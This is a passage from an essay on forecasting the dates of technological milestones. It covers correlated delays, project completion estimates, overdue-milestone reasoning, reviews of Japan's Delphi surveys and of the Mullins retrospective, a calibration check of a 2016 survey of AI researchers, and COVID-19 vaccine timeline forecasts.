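This share equals the correlation ρ between gaps. Suppose each gap has a standard deviation of one year, and half the variance comes from the general pace. The share is then 0.5, so the one-year delay adds half a year to each remaining gap, and the last milestone moves to year 8 (3 + 2.5 + 2.5). With a share of 0.2, it moves to year 7.4.

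As more milestones arrive, the forecaster should give more weight to the average delay so far. The weight is n/(n + k), as in the earlier battery example, but n is now the number of completed gaps, and k is the variance specific to each step divided by the variance due to the general pace. Here k is 1. If the second gap also takes three years, the average delay is one year and its weight is 2/3. The third gap should then take 2.7 years, which puts the last milestone in year 8.7. If the second gap takes two years as planned, the average delay falls to half a year and the last milestone is expected in year 7.3.

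The delay also changes the range. If the errors follow a bell curve, the original 80% range for the last milestone was year 2.9 to year 9.1. After the first milestone arrives in year 3, the range is year 6.2 to year 9.8. It is narrower because the length of the first gap is now known and the forecaster has learned something about the general pace.

### Evidence from engineering projects

Managers of ordinary projects make this choice whenever they revise a completion date. A common formula is:

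expected finish = time elapsed + planned time remaining / speed

A manager who treats past delays as local uses a speed of 1. To treat them as general, the manager divides the planned time for the completed work by the time it took. In the example, two years of planned work took three years, so the speed is 2/3. With four planned years remaining, the formula gives year 7 for a speed of 1 and year 9 for a speed of 2/3. A blended version starts with a speed of 1 and moves towards the measured speed as the project advances. In the example, a third of the planned work is complete, so the blended speed is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 8/9, which gives year 7.5.

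*Improving Project Estimates at Completion through Progress-Based Performance Factors* (2024) compares 71 versions of the formula on 65 construction projects, with 19 forecasts for each project.

| How the formula treats past delays | Average error, as a share of planned duration |
|---|---|
| As local | 11.8% |
| As general | 24.2% |
| Blended, as in the example | 12.6% |
| Best of the 71 versions | 11.6% |

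Treating every delay as general doubled the average error, partly because the speed measured early in a project reflects very little work. The blend was slightly worse than treating delays as local. The best version, which used cost performance instead of speed, was only slightly better, and some of its lead may be luck because it was the best of 71 versions. Construction is also familiar work, and managers can often add workers to catch up, so delays in a new technology may be more general.

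Other tests support combining sources of information. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2017), in *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing*, used a method that gives recent performance more weight. On 23 real projects, its forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of the most accurate earlier methods, especially when data from similar past projects were added.

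Caron and Ruggeri (2016), in *Project Management in the Oil & Gas Industry*, combined a project's own record with past projects and expert judgement, and their forecasts were more accurate than the standard formula's. They also suggest asking what caused a project's past performance and whether the cause will persist. A forecaster who knows that a fire caused the delay doesn't need a statistical estimate of how much of it will persist. Without such knowledge, she needs past sequences of milestones to estimate that share, and these may be scarce. Caron and Ruggeri say that a typical engineering company struggles to find more than five projects similar to its current one.

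### When a milestone is overdue

A forecaster can learn from a delay before the milestone arrives. Suppose gaps average two years, and three years have passed since the last milestone. How much longer she should expect to wait depends on how the gaps vary. The table compares three patterns with the same average.

| Pattern of gaps | Chance of waiting more than three years | Average further wait after three years |
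|---|---|---|
| Fairly regular: any length from zero to four years is equally likely | 25% | 0.5 years |
| Random arrivals at a constant rate | 22% | 2 years |
| Heavy-tailed: the chance of waiting more than t years is (2/(2 + t))² | 16% | 5 years |

If milestones arrive at a constant rate, the time already spent waiting doesn't change the expected remaining wait. If the gaps between milestones are heavy-tailed, the current gap is probably one of the long ones, because a short one would already have ended. A few extremely long waits raise the average remaining wait to five years, but half of these waits end within another 2.1 years.

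*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), which studies how long stored facts remain current, points out that under a lognormal distribution the chance of an ending, given that it hasn't happened yet, rises to a peak and then falls. For a gap between milestones with a median of 12 months and an 80% range of 4 to 36 months, the peak comes after about ten and a half months. The median remaining wait is 12 months at the start, 9.4 months after one year without the milestone, and 13 months after three years.

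Waiting can also change the forecast when the rate is constant but unknown. This is one cause of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer left. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect doesn't require the rate to fall over time. Suppose a field is equally likely to be fast, with gaps averaging one year, or slow, with gaps averaging three. The chance of waiting at least three years is e^(−3), or 5%, in a fast field and e^(−1), or 37%, in a slow one. After three years without the milestone, the chance that the field is slow has risen from 50% to 88%, and the expected further wait is 2.8 years. The expected length of every later gap is now 2.8 years too.

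The milestone may also be impossible. Suppose the forecaster initially gave this a 20% chance, and otherwise expected the milestone to arrive at random after an average wait of two years. After three years without it, the chance that it is impossible is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−1.5)), or 53%. After six years it is 83%. If the milestone is possible, the expected further wait is still two years, so a forecaster who reports only that figure would leave out the rising chance that it will never arrive.

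In Yin and Wang's model of technological records, let t be the number of further attempts needed to set an overdue record, divided by the number made since the last record. When the further wait is short compared with all the attempts made so far, t has a probability density of about 1/(t + 1)², so the chance that t is greater than x is 1/(1 + x). This chance is one half when x = 1, so the median further wait equals the wait since the last record. The 80% range is very wide, from one ninth of the wait so far to nine times as long.

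After 300 attempts without a record, the rule gives a median wait of another 300. If there have been 3,000 attempts in total, the model's fuller formula gives a median of about 250. These waits are measured in attempts, not years.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed the same rule for calendar time, and for almost anything that has a beginning and an end. He argued that an observer probably isn't seeing a phenomenon at a special moment in its life. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves objected to applying one rule regardless of what else is known about the phenomenon. A forecaster with a good record of similar gaps, all between one and four years long, shouldn't predict another three years just because three have passed.

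### When progress is accelerating

In Li and colleagues' model of self-improving software, where the gaps between doublings shrink, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average. This holds even between doublings and however early or late the previous ones came. As the end of the chain approaches, forecasters' uncertainty therefore falls only in proportion to the time remaining.

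Even a good forecast can have a predicted end date that keeps slipping between milestones. With the earlier figures, the next doubling should take 4.5 months on average and the whole remaining series 19 months. Because doublings arrive at a constant rate during each gap, after a month without a doubling the estimate is still 19 months, so the end date has slipped by a month. When the doubling arrives, the remaining time falls to 14.5 months and the end date moves 4.5 months earlier. If the doubling took 4.5 months, the end date is back where it started. If it took nine, the end date is 4.5 months later than at the start.

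Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes a year must begin while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months if it is to have a 95% chance of being ready before the process ends. In the example, the next doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, so it is already too late to have that chance, even though the average remaining time is 19 months.

In practice, the forecaster would also have to learn whether the gaps are shrinking at all. Li and colleagues' results imply that an observer who knows the initial pace needs to see about eight or nine doublings to distinguish these shrinking gaps from constant ones, with a 5% chance of error either way. By then, only about a tenth of the expected total time remains.

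### Revising a list of dates

As in the vaccine example, a list of dates doesn't determine how the forecast should be revised. If a forecaster published only the years 2, 4 and 6, and the first milestone arrives in year 3, she could leave the other dates alone, which would cut the second gap to one year. She could also move them to years 5 and 7, or to 6 and 9. Readers can't tell whether she is following her earlier reasoning or has changed her mind.

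However, someone who forecasts dates can avoid this problem by giving joint probabilities, meaning a probability for each combination of dates. Suppose she had published these:

| First milestone | Last milestone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Year 6 | 40% |
| Year 2 | Year 9 | 10% |
| Year 3 | Year 7 | 20% |
| Year 3 | Year 9 | 30% |

When the first milestone arrives in year 3, only the last two rows remain possible. Together they had a probability of 50%, so the last milestone now has a 40% chance (20/50) of arriving in year 7 and a 60% chance of arriving in year 9. She has revised her forecast as precisely as any gap forecaster could, and her table contains the same information as a forecast of the gaps.

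The objection is correct, but a joint forecast of six milestones with five possible dates each can have thousands of combinations. A forecaster would need a formula to assign probabilities to them, and one of the simplest uses a few gaps between milestones and a shared pace. She could also publish a few conditional dates, such as when she expects the last milestone if the first arrives in year 3.

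A forecaster who predicts gaps can also revise her forecast badly. If she assumes that the gaps are independent, she will leave her estimates of later gaps unchanged, even after five delays in a row.

### Keeping and scoring the original forecast

After each delay, a gap forecaster can restart the chain from the present. This is often the right way to revise, but it can hide a bad forecast if she keeps only the latest version. Suppose she expects a milestone to arrive at random, with an average wait of two years. Each January she reports that it hasn't arrived and that she expects it in another two years. Every update follows correctly from her assumptions. But if the milestone still hasn't arrived after ten years, her original forecast gave a wait that long only an e^(−5), or 0.7%, chance. The forecast's 80% range ended at 4.6 years, so she should have counted it as a miss long before then.

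A forecaster should save every version of a forecast with its date and the reason for each change, and score the original as well as the revisions. If she updates only on dates fixed in advance, such as every January, she can't improve her average score by adding many easy forecasts just before the milestone arrives.

The original forecasts also help show what went wrong, so discarding them when restarting each chain would destroy evidence. Caron and Ruggeri argue that if projects miss their targets because of execution, some should finish early and others late. If nearly all of them finish late, the forecasts were probably too optimistic.

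Over many chains, revisions should average about zero, since a forecaster who expects to postpone a predicted date should postpone it now. Counting revisions without regard to their size can mislead. In Li and colleagues' model, most updates make the date later even when the forecaster has made no mistake, because many small delays offset a few large jumps to earlier dates.

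## How dated technology forecasts have turned out

Reviewers of Japan's technology forecasts found that about 70% had come true at least in part. In a study of mostly American and United Nations forecasts, the success rate was about 35%. These rates are a poor guide to who forecast better, because the Japanese reviewers counted anything that had happened by the time of their review, while the other study counted only events close to the predicted date. Neither compared stated probabilities with outcomes, so neither measured calibration directly. A review of AI forecasts did measure it, but covered only 32 tasks and the first few years after a survey.

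### Japan's surveys of experts

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, looking up to 30 years ahead. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer the same questions again. Experts estimate when each advance, known as a topic, will happen, and the median answer becomes the forecast date. The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 responses, and the fifth had 1,149 topics and 2,385 responses.

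In 2009, twelve panels of experts reviewed the first five surveys and sorted the topics into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics had been at least partly realised. The panels didn't compare forecast years with actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when a topic had been realised.

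The 70% therefore measures how much of what the experts described has happened, not whether they got the dates right. A topic forecast for 1980 counted as a success even if it came true in 2008, and one forecast for 2015 counted as a failure if it hadn't happened by 2009. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) nevertheless uses the share of topics realised to estimate how reliable experts are.

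The share also depends on how long the reviewers wait. Yokoo found that more topics become fully realised over time, but that about 30% remain unrealised even after decades, because they are too difficult or no longer matter. Comparing the surveys at the same age is therefore fairer. The Institute for Future Technology, a Japanese research body, made this comparison in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), using reviews made a little under 20 years after each survey.

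| Survey | Year of review | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of forecasts that were fully realised fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%. But the fifth survey had slightly fewer outright failures than the first, so the main change was from full to partial successes.

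This is partly because the questions changed. Topics about a technology coming into widespread use grew from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. The institute notes that reviewers find these topics hard to judge and often call them partly realised. Topics about explaining a natural phenomenon grew from 1% to 6%.

The later surveys also contained far fewer short-term forecasts, which are easier to get right. These made up 24% of the topics in the first survey and less than 2% in the fifth. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of short-term topics and 10% of all others have fully come true after 20 years. The success rate would then be 22% with the first survey's mix and 11% with the fifth's, so the rate could halve without the experts getting any worse at forecasting.

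The institute later reviewed the sixth and seventh surveys, from 1997 and 2001, on NISTEP's behalf. Its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics, and again about 70% had come true at least in part. As before, a topic only had to come true by the time of the review. Researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then asked NISTEP's network of experts about unclear cases. People with experience of earlier surveys made the final judgements.

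The 1,596 topics include 147 from the fifth survey that earlier reviewers had already judged unrealised. If all 147 were still unrealised, the rate for the other 1,449 topics would be about 77%. But the standard for partial success was low. A topic qualified if only some of its parts had happened, or if its definition was unclear but it had come true to some degree, so a forecaster could do well by being vague.

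### Dates that were too late and dates that kept moving

The panels didn't score dates, but some of Yokoo's results show how far off the dates could be. In each of the first five surveys, experts had expected some topics to come true only after the 20-year review. By the time of that review, 20% to 30% of these topics had come true at least in part. The experts weren't necessarily too pessimistic, because a calibrated forecaster whose median is 2015 might well give a 30% chance that the milestone arrives by 2009.

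However, the errors varied by field. In the fifth survey's life science section, experts had expected 46 topics to be realized after 2010, but reviewers judged that 29 of them had been realized at least in part by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were realized earlier than predicted. Whole fields can move faster or slower than experts expect, so forecasts within a field can err in the same direction.

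The early arrivals also depended on counting partly realised topics as realised. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that came true more than five years early, but the panels had judged all of them only partly realised. The topics included space tourism, AI that imitates the brain's thought process, and an explanation of the neurobiological basis of human emotion. Under a stricter test, some or all of the thirteen would have counted as unrealised in 2009.

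Cloning is a clearer case of a forecast that was too late. NISTEP carried out its sixth survey just before scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an ordinary body cell. The experts surveyed had predicted that livestock would be cloned from such cells in 2015. In 1971, experts had predicted a similar technique in laboratory animals for 2000, which was closer. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming.

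Other predicted dates moved later with every survey. The table shows two topics that NISTEP and its predecessors asked about repeatedly, with small changes in wording.

| Survey | Preventing the spread of cancer in the body | Controlling road traffic across a city |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | not listed | 1983 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 1997 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 2003 |

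In 1977, experts thought a way to stop cancer spreading was 16 years off. In 1992, they still thought it was 15 or 19 years off, so the predicted date had slipped by about as many years as had passed. Scoring the forecasts from 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992 as separate failures would count much the same mistake four times. The first five surveys contain 4,320 topics, but many are repeats like these, so they provide much less evidence than 4,320 independent forecasts would.

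From 1982 to 1992, the cancer question appeared under both medicine and life science, so each survey has two dates for it, three or four years apart. Different groups of experts can therefore give dates several years apart, even when they answer the same question in the same survey.

Some forecasts failed because they specified a method instead of a result. In 1992, experts predicted that an international ISDN network, an early system for sending data over telephone lines, would reach almost every country by 2004. The reviewers marked this as unrealised because another technology had taken its place. Forecasts that described what people would do with a network did better. Experts predicted in 1971 that travellers would be able to book transport and hotels around the world, and in 1992 that people would browse electronic libraries of text, pictures and film. Both predictions came true, although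 neither mentioned the Internet.

Technical problems were the most common reason forecasts failed. The experts had predicted an HIV vaccine for 2003 and wide industrial use of room-temperature superconductors for 2008, but neither existed when the panels met in 2009. Cost was another major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space. Social problems also prevented some predicted developments, such as the disposal of highly radioactive waste, which experts had expected by 2009.

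### Agreement among experts is not a probability range

For each topic, the Japanese surveys publish the range of years that contains the middle half of the experts' answers. This range measures only how much the experts disagreed, so it shouldn't be read as having a 50% chance of containing the outcome. If a hundred experts all name 2015, the published range has no width, even if each of them thinks that any year from 2005 to 2040 is possible.

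Asking experts again also narrows the range of predicted dates. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared experts' answers in the tenth survey before and after they saw everyone's responses. The spread shrank in about half of the topics, to around five years. The median changed in about a fifth, generally to a date two or three years later. The experts had learned what their colleagues thought, but nothing new about the technology. A reader who treats the narrower range as a probability range will therefore be more confident without having better evidence.

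Counting how often the range contained the actual date would test it, but the panels found those dates too difficult to establish.

### Scoring forecasts against their dates

Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which scores forecasts on their dates. It covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead, on subjects from spacecraft to population growth. Mullins and her colleagues at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology found 761 specific enough to assess and could establish what had happened for 435.

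Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 looked ten years ahead, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000 had a wider window, from 1991 to 2009. If a forecast gave its own range of dates, Mullins used that instead. A forecast failed if the event happened outside the window or hadn't happened at all.

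By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for the 128 technology forecasts, 41% for population forecasts and 18% for economic forecasts. One of the documents was *The Year 2000*, a well-known 1967 book of predictions by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Mullins could check 32 of its forecasts, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate hardly changed with the forecast period. It was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 36% for those further out. But the window for counting a forecast as successful grew with the period, and was three times as wide at 30 years as at ten. Similar success rates therefore suggest that errors at 30 years were also about three times as large. An earlier study by the same consultancy, which covered only technology, found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter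 ones.

The differences between methods were larger. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numerical data | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgement | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concluded that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. This matters for gap-based forecasts because they also rely on past data. But the comparison is weak because it partly reflects differences between individual reports, not just between forecasting methods. Almost all of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, and all 37 of the forecasts that described trends without numbers came from one NASA report.

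Results varied just as much between documents that used the same method. Of the studies that extended numerical trends, NASA's *Outlook for Space* had a success rate of 68%, a United Nations study of urban population had 43%, and one on agriculture had 20%. A city's population usually changes gradually, whereas Gordon and Helmer asked their experts about inventions that didn't exist yet. The experts' low score may reflect harder questions as well as worse judgement.

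The RAND report also contained some odd forecasts. In one, the experts expected the military to have a light rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942. Mullins's team assumed it was misreading such forecasts. Overall, 41% of the forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation to determine whether they had come true.

According to Mullins, the forecast dates were about as likely to be too early as too late. However, a forecast's timing error can be measured only if the event has happened. As with unfinished gaps, leaving out forecasts of events that haven't happened hides some of the dates that were too early.

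The 35% success rate doesn't show that the forecasters were overconfident, either. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 20 years, with an 80% range of 8 to 48 years and a lognormal distribution. The chance that it arrives between years 14 and 26, the window Mullins would allow, is 35%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with ranges this wide would therefore have the same success rate as the documents in the study, but so could a badly overconfident one who was certain of every date.

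Mullins would have needed probabilities to tell them apart, and old forecasts rarely include probabilities. She also tried to use the forecasts' method, subject, time frame and origin to predict which would succeed, but could not build a model that worked.

Together, the Japanese and American reviews fit the idea that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. But the 70% and 35% figures come from different forecasts scored under different rules, and many of Mullins's forecasts weren't about technology. A proper test would require scoring the same forecasts on both whether the events happened and when.

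### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing computer code. The researchers gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. Because these forecasts include probabilities, they can be checked for calibration.

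Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for laboratories to build each system, so he checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible within that time, and he judged that ten were.

The match is close because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The table groups the tasks by median forecast. The expected numbers come from interpolating linearly between the researchers' percentiles to find the probability at five and a half years.

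| Median forecast | Tasks | Expected by the cutoff | Judged feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8.5 years | 13 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 10 years | 15 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Tasks that researchers thought were close took longer than expected, while tasks they thought were ten years away came much faster. Levermore says AI had progressed faster than expected at generating text and writing code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots. For example, he judged it feasible for AI to write good Python code, which the researchers had given a median of ten years, but not to fold laundry as well as people do, which they had given five and a half.

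Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. To calculate it, he rounded each probability down to the last percentile the researchers had given, or up to 10% if it was lower than that. This put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. The squared errors are:

- for the tasks at 10%, of which six were feasible: 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04
- for the tasks at 50%, of which three were feasible: 7 × 0.25 = 1.75
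- for the task at 90%, which was feasible: 0.01

They add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. Levermore worried that the rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it seems to have made little difference, since the straight-line probabilities give about 0.22.

He then tested whether other dates would have done better. If the researchers had expected every task to take 1.2 times as long, their score would have worsened to 0.25, and at 1.5 times it would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures). Dividing the times by 1.2 would have given 0.24, and dividing them by 1.5 would have given 0.29. The original dates scored best, which he takes as slight evidence in favour of the researchers' other forecasts.

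The evidence is weak because only a few tasks decide the result. Five of them had medians of five or five and a half years, so even a small delay pushes those dates past the cutoff. The main error was that some kinds of task came sooner than expected and others later, and moving every date in the same direction can't correct that.

A forecaster who agreed with the researchers that about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible, but had no idea which, could have given each task a 28% chance. This simple baseline would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers' forecasts. The forecasts for electronic components were also only slightly better than such a baseline.

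The researchers did know something about which tasks were easier. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. That single shuffle was unlucky, as the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 with his rounding, but 0.21 is still clearly better. The researchers probably made the probabilities differ more between tasks than their knowledge justified.

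The outcomes are also uncertain, because Levermore counted only results that laboratories had made public and some of his judgements were subjective. His 90% range for the number of feasible tasks was 7 to 15. The researchers had been much too cautious if the true number was 15, and slightly too optimistic if it was 7. The 32 tasks all belong to one fast-moving field, so they aren't independent tests. AI Impacts also asked other researchers for the chance that each task would be feasible within a fixed number of years, but Levermore didn't score those answers because none of the periods had ended.

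Accuracy over five years may be only weak evidence of accuracy over longer periods. The same survey's median date for human-level AI was 2056, and Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well in the short term also do so in the long term.

The survey is a better test now that the median date has passed for 28 of its 32 tasks, as it had by mid-2026, ten years after the survey. If the medians were well calibrated, about half of those 28 tasks should have been feasible by their dates. The 15 tasks with ten-year medians are the most informative, since Levermore had already judged six of them feasible in early 2023. The other nine include reading text aloud better than people do, producing a top-forty song and assembling any LEGO set from its instructions. If at least two of these nine became feasible by mid-2026, the researchers' dates were too late for most of the 15.

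## How forecasts built from typical gaps have turned out

Vaccine developers, chip makers and spacecraft engineers all work through standard stages, so their records can show how long each stage usually takes and how accurate forecasts are when they add up those times. Vaccines have the most detailed records. In early 2020, adding up the usual gaps gave a date of around 2030 or later for a COVID-19 vaccine, but regulators authorised one before the end of 2020. Forecasters who shortened the gaps to allow for the pandemic came much closer, and so did officials who simply named a date. In 1984, however, officials had also named a date for progress towards an AIDS vaccine, and there is still no such vaccine.

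### How long vaccines usually take

A new vaccine normally goes through preclinical studies in the laboratory and in animals, then three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 is a small safety trial, phase 2 looks for an immune response in a larger group, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in thousands of people. A regulator then reviews the results.

Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, collected data on 605 projects for vaccines against infectious diseases between 1998 and 2009. They left out abandoned projects when timing the phases.

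| Phase | Average length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Phase 1 | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Phase 2 | 2.9 years | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3 | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| Regulator's review | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |

The average phase lengths in vaccine development add up to 10.7 years, and only about 6% of vaccines that start preclinical work reach the market. Pronker and colleagues assumed that phases never overlap, but some did in 2020.

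The total is a poor guide to any single vaccine because the phases vary so much in length. If the lengths are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 4.4 years, and a lognormal distribution gives an 80% range of about 6 to 16 years. If long phases always go together, the range widens to about 3 to 21 years.

Development times and success rates also vary by disease. Vaccines for pandemic influenza took 8.5 years, and 14% reached the market. HIV vaccines took 17 years to get through phase 3, and no developer had submitted one to a regulator. Novelty seems to affect the chance of success more than the development time. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, a cost model for planning research, allows 12.5 years before regulatory review for both a complex vaccine and an "unprecedented" one. But its success rates imply that 2.9% of complex vaccines get through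 phase 3, compared with 0.4% of unprecedented ones.

A more recent dataset shows that an average of completed gaps can be very misleading. In *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines*, MacPherson, Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) followed 220 development efforts registered since 2005. Nine led to a US licence, taking an average of 4.4 years from the start of phase 2. The median was only 1.8 years, and the range was 6.4 weeks to 13.9 years. The four fastest were vaccines for the 2009 influenza pandemic, which manufacturers made with established methods. Only two of the nine were for diseases other than influenza. The Ebola vaccine took 5.0 years and the dengue vaccine took 12.7.

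The 4.4-year figure also excludes unfinished gaps. Of the 76 efforts that reached phase 2, 67 still had no licence. Using the Kaplan–Meier method to allow for this, MacPherson and colleagues put the chance of a licence within ten years of starting phase 2 at 10%, or 3.2% excluding pandemic influenza. They noted that earlier estimates of the chance of getting from phase 1 to a licence ranged from 2% to 39%. *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs*, which covers trials up to January 2020, gives 39.6% for vaccines with an industrial sponsor. A forecaster's choice of reference class could therefore make success look either very unlikely or fairly likely.

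A forecaster has to decide when a gap begins. *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* puts the development time of the Ebola vaccine at about 27 years, while *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* puts it at five. The longer figure presumably includes early research, and the shorter one covers only the fast-tracked programme. Either could be reasonable, but a forecaster who starts from a known virus and a partly developed method needs the shorter one.

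### Adding up the gaps for COVID-19

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Adding Pronker and colleagues' averages to that date gives a predicted vaccine date of late 2030. The US Food and Drug Administration issued its first emergency authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine, the one from Pfizer–BioNTech, by 11 December 2020, according to *An analysis of the waning effect of COVID-19 vaccinations*. The European Commission granted the same vaccine a conditional marketing authorisation on 21 December, and full US approval followed in August 2021.

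If phase lengths are independent, the standard deviations in the table imply that a typical project has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of finishing within a year. If a project's phases always run long or short together, the chance is about 1 in 400. The estimates differ because they assume different correlations between phase lengths, which can't be worked out from the phase averages.

Both figures are for a single project, but only the fastest of many projects had to finish for the milestone to be reached. Suppose 80 projects start and about five (6%) succeed. If short phases tend to occur together within a project, but the projects are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the five finishes within a year is about 1%. That is still far too low, so the number of competitors explains only part of the error.

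A longer list of steps gave an even later date. In *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, published in the New York Times on 30 April 2020, Thompson (2020) wrote that the record for developing an entirely new vaccine was at least four years. According to a summary of the article, a typical timetable implied a date of May 2036, while the hope at the time was August 2021. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* lists academic research, building factories and distribution among the steps. Much of the academic research already existed, so a forecaster starting in 2020 shouldn't have allowed the full time for it.

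In April 2020, FiercePharma's *It could take 5 years for 2 leading COVID-19 vaccines to debut* reported forecasts that the analytics company Clarivate had made using machine learning. Clarivate gave Moderna's vaccine a 5% chance of success, with 5.2 years to approval, and Inovio's a 15% chance, with 5.5 years. It said its forecast would change if Moderna kept to its plan of starting phase 3 as early as that autumn, and Moderna started in July. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine for emergency use that December and fully approved it in January 2022. Inovio's vaccine never received a licence.

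### Forecasts with shorter gaps

Other forecasters kept the phases but changed their lengths. Vladimir Shnaydman and Jack Scannell simulated 80 vaccine projects, 75 of them still in preclinical work, in *COVID-19 Vaccines* (Applied Clinical Trials, April 2020). They assumed that the phases would overlap and be much shorter than usual. At least one vaccine won approval within 18 months in about 60% of their 1,000 simulations, and approval within 24 months was very likely. The European authorisation came within eight months of publication.

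They called their inputs crude, and at least one result looks wrong. They report that increasing each project's chance of success by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, would raise the chance of an approval within 18 months from 60% to 80%. But they assumed the projects were independent, in which case the chance could rise to 66% at most. This may not affect the 60% forecast, but it makes the comparison a poor guide to what would speed up a vaccine.

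In October 2020, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues published *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, which used a more detailed simulation. They interviewed 16 experts, showed them how long past vaccines had taken and asked how long each phase would take this time. The table compares the experts' answers with how long simple vaccines took in the past, converted to months.

| Phase | Past simple vaccines | Best case | Most likely | Worst case |
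|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 40 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Phase 1 | 19 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Phase 2 | 26 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Phase 3 | 28 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Approval | not given | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 113 before approval | 12 | 27 | 50 |

The most likely times add up to 27 months, so a vaccine started in January 2020 would be approved in April 2022. The simulation gave a 50% chance of an approval a year earlier, by the end of April 2021. Some vaccines were already in phase 3, and any one of more than 200 candidates could be the first to succeed. The simulation also lowered a vaccine's chances if another using the same technology failed.

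McDonnell and colleagues put the chance of an approval by the end of 2020 at less than 2%, rising to 85% by the end of 2021. Their definition excluded emergency authorisations but included conditional ones from strict regulators, so the European decision counts. That decision came before the end of 2020, four months ahead of their median date. If they had required full US approval, which came in August 2021, the forecast would have looked good.

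The model's use of the experts' answers may explain part of the error. It took the 20th percentile of the answers as the best case and the 80th as the worst, and drew the length of each phase from a triangular distribution. If the best case was the bottom of the triangle, no phase could be shorter than the experts' 20th percentile. The model also set the times for mRNA vaccines, such as Pfizer's and Moderna's, at 90% of the standard ones. Phase 3 and approval together would then take at least 3.6 months. Both companies began phase 3 on 27 July, so the model could not have produced an approval before mid-November, and an approval by the end of December required both steps to go almost as fast as the model allowed. Pfizer's vaccine took 4.8 months from the start of phase 3 to European authorisation.

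The experts also gave a well-funded vaccine only a 46% chance of passing phase 3, compared with 60% to 70% in the past, because they expected weak candidates to get through the early phases more easily than usual. McDonnell and colleagues also expected manufacturing to be slower than it was. They thought it would probably take more than a year after approval to make enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical staff. By early February 2021, countries had given more than 100 million doses, enough to give each of those workers two, though many went to other people.

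### What officials and experts expected

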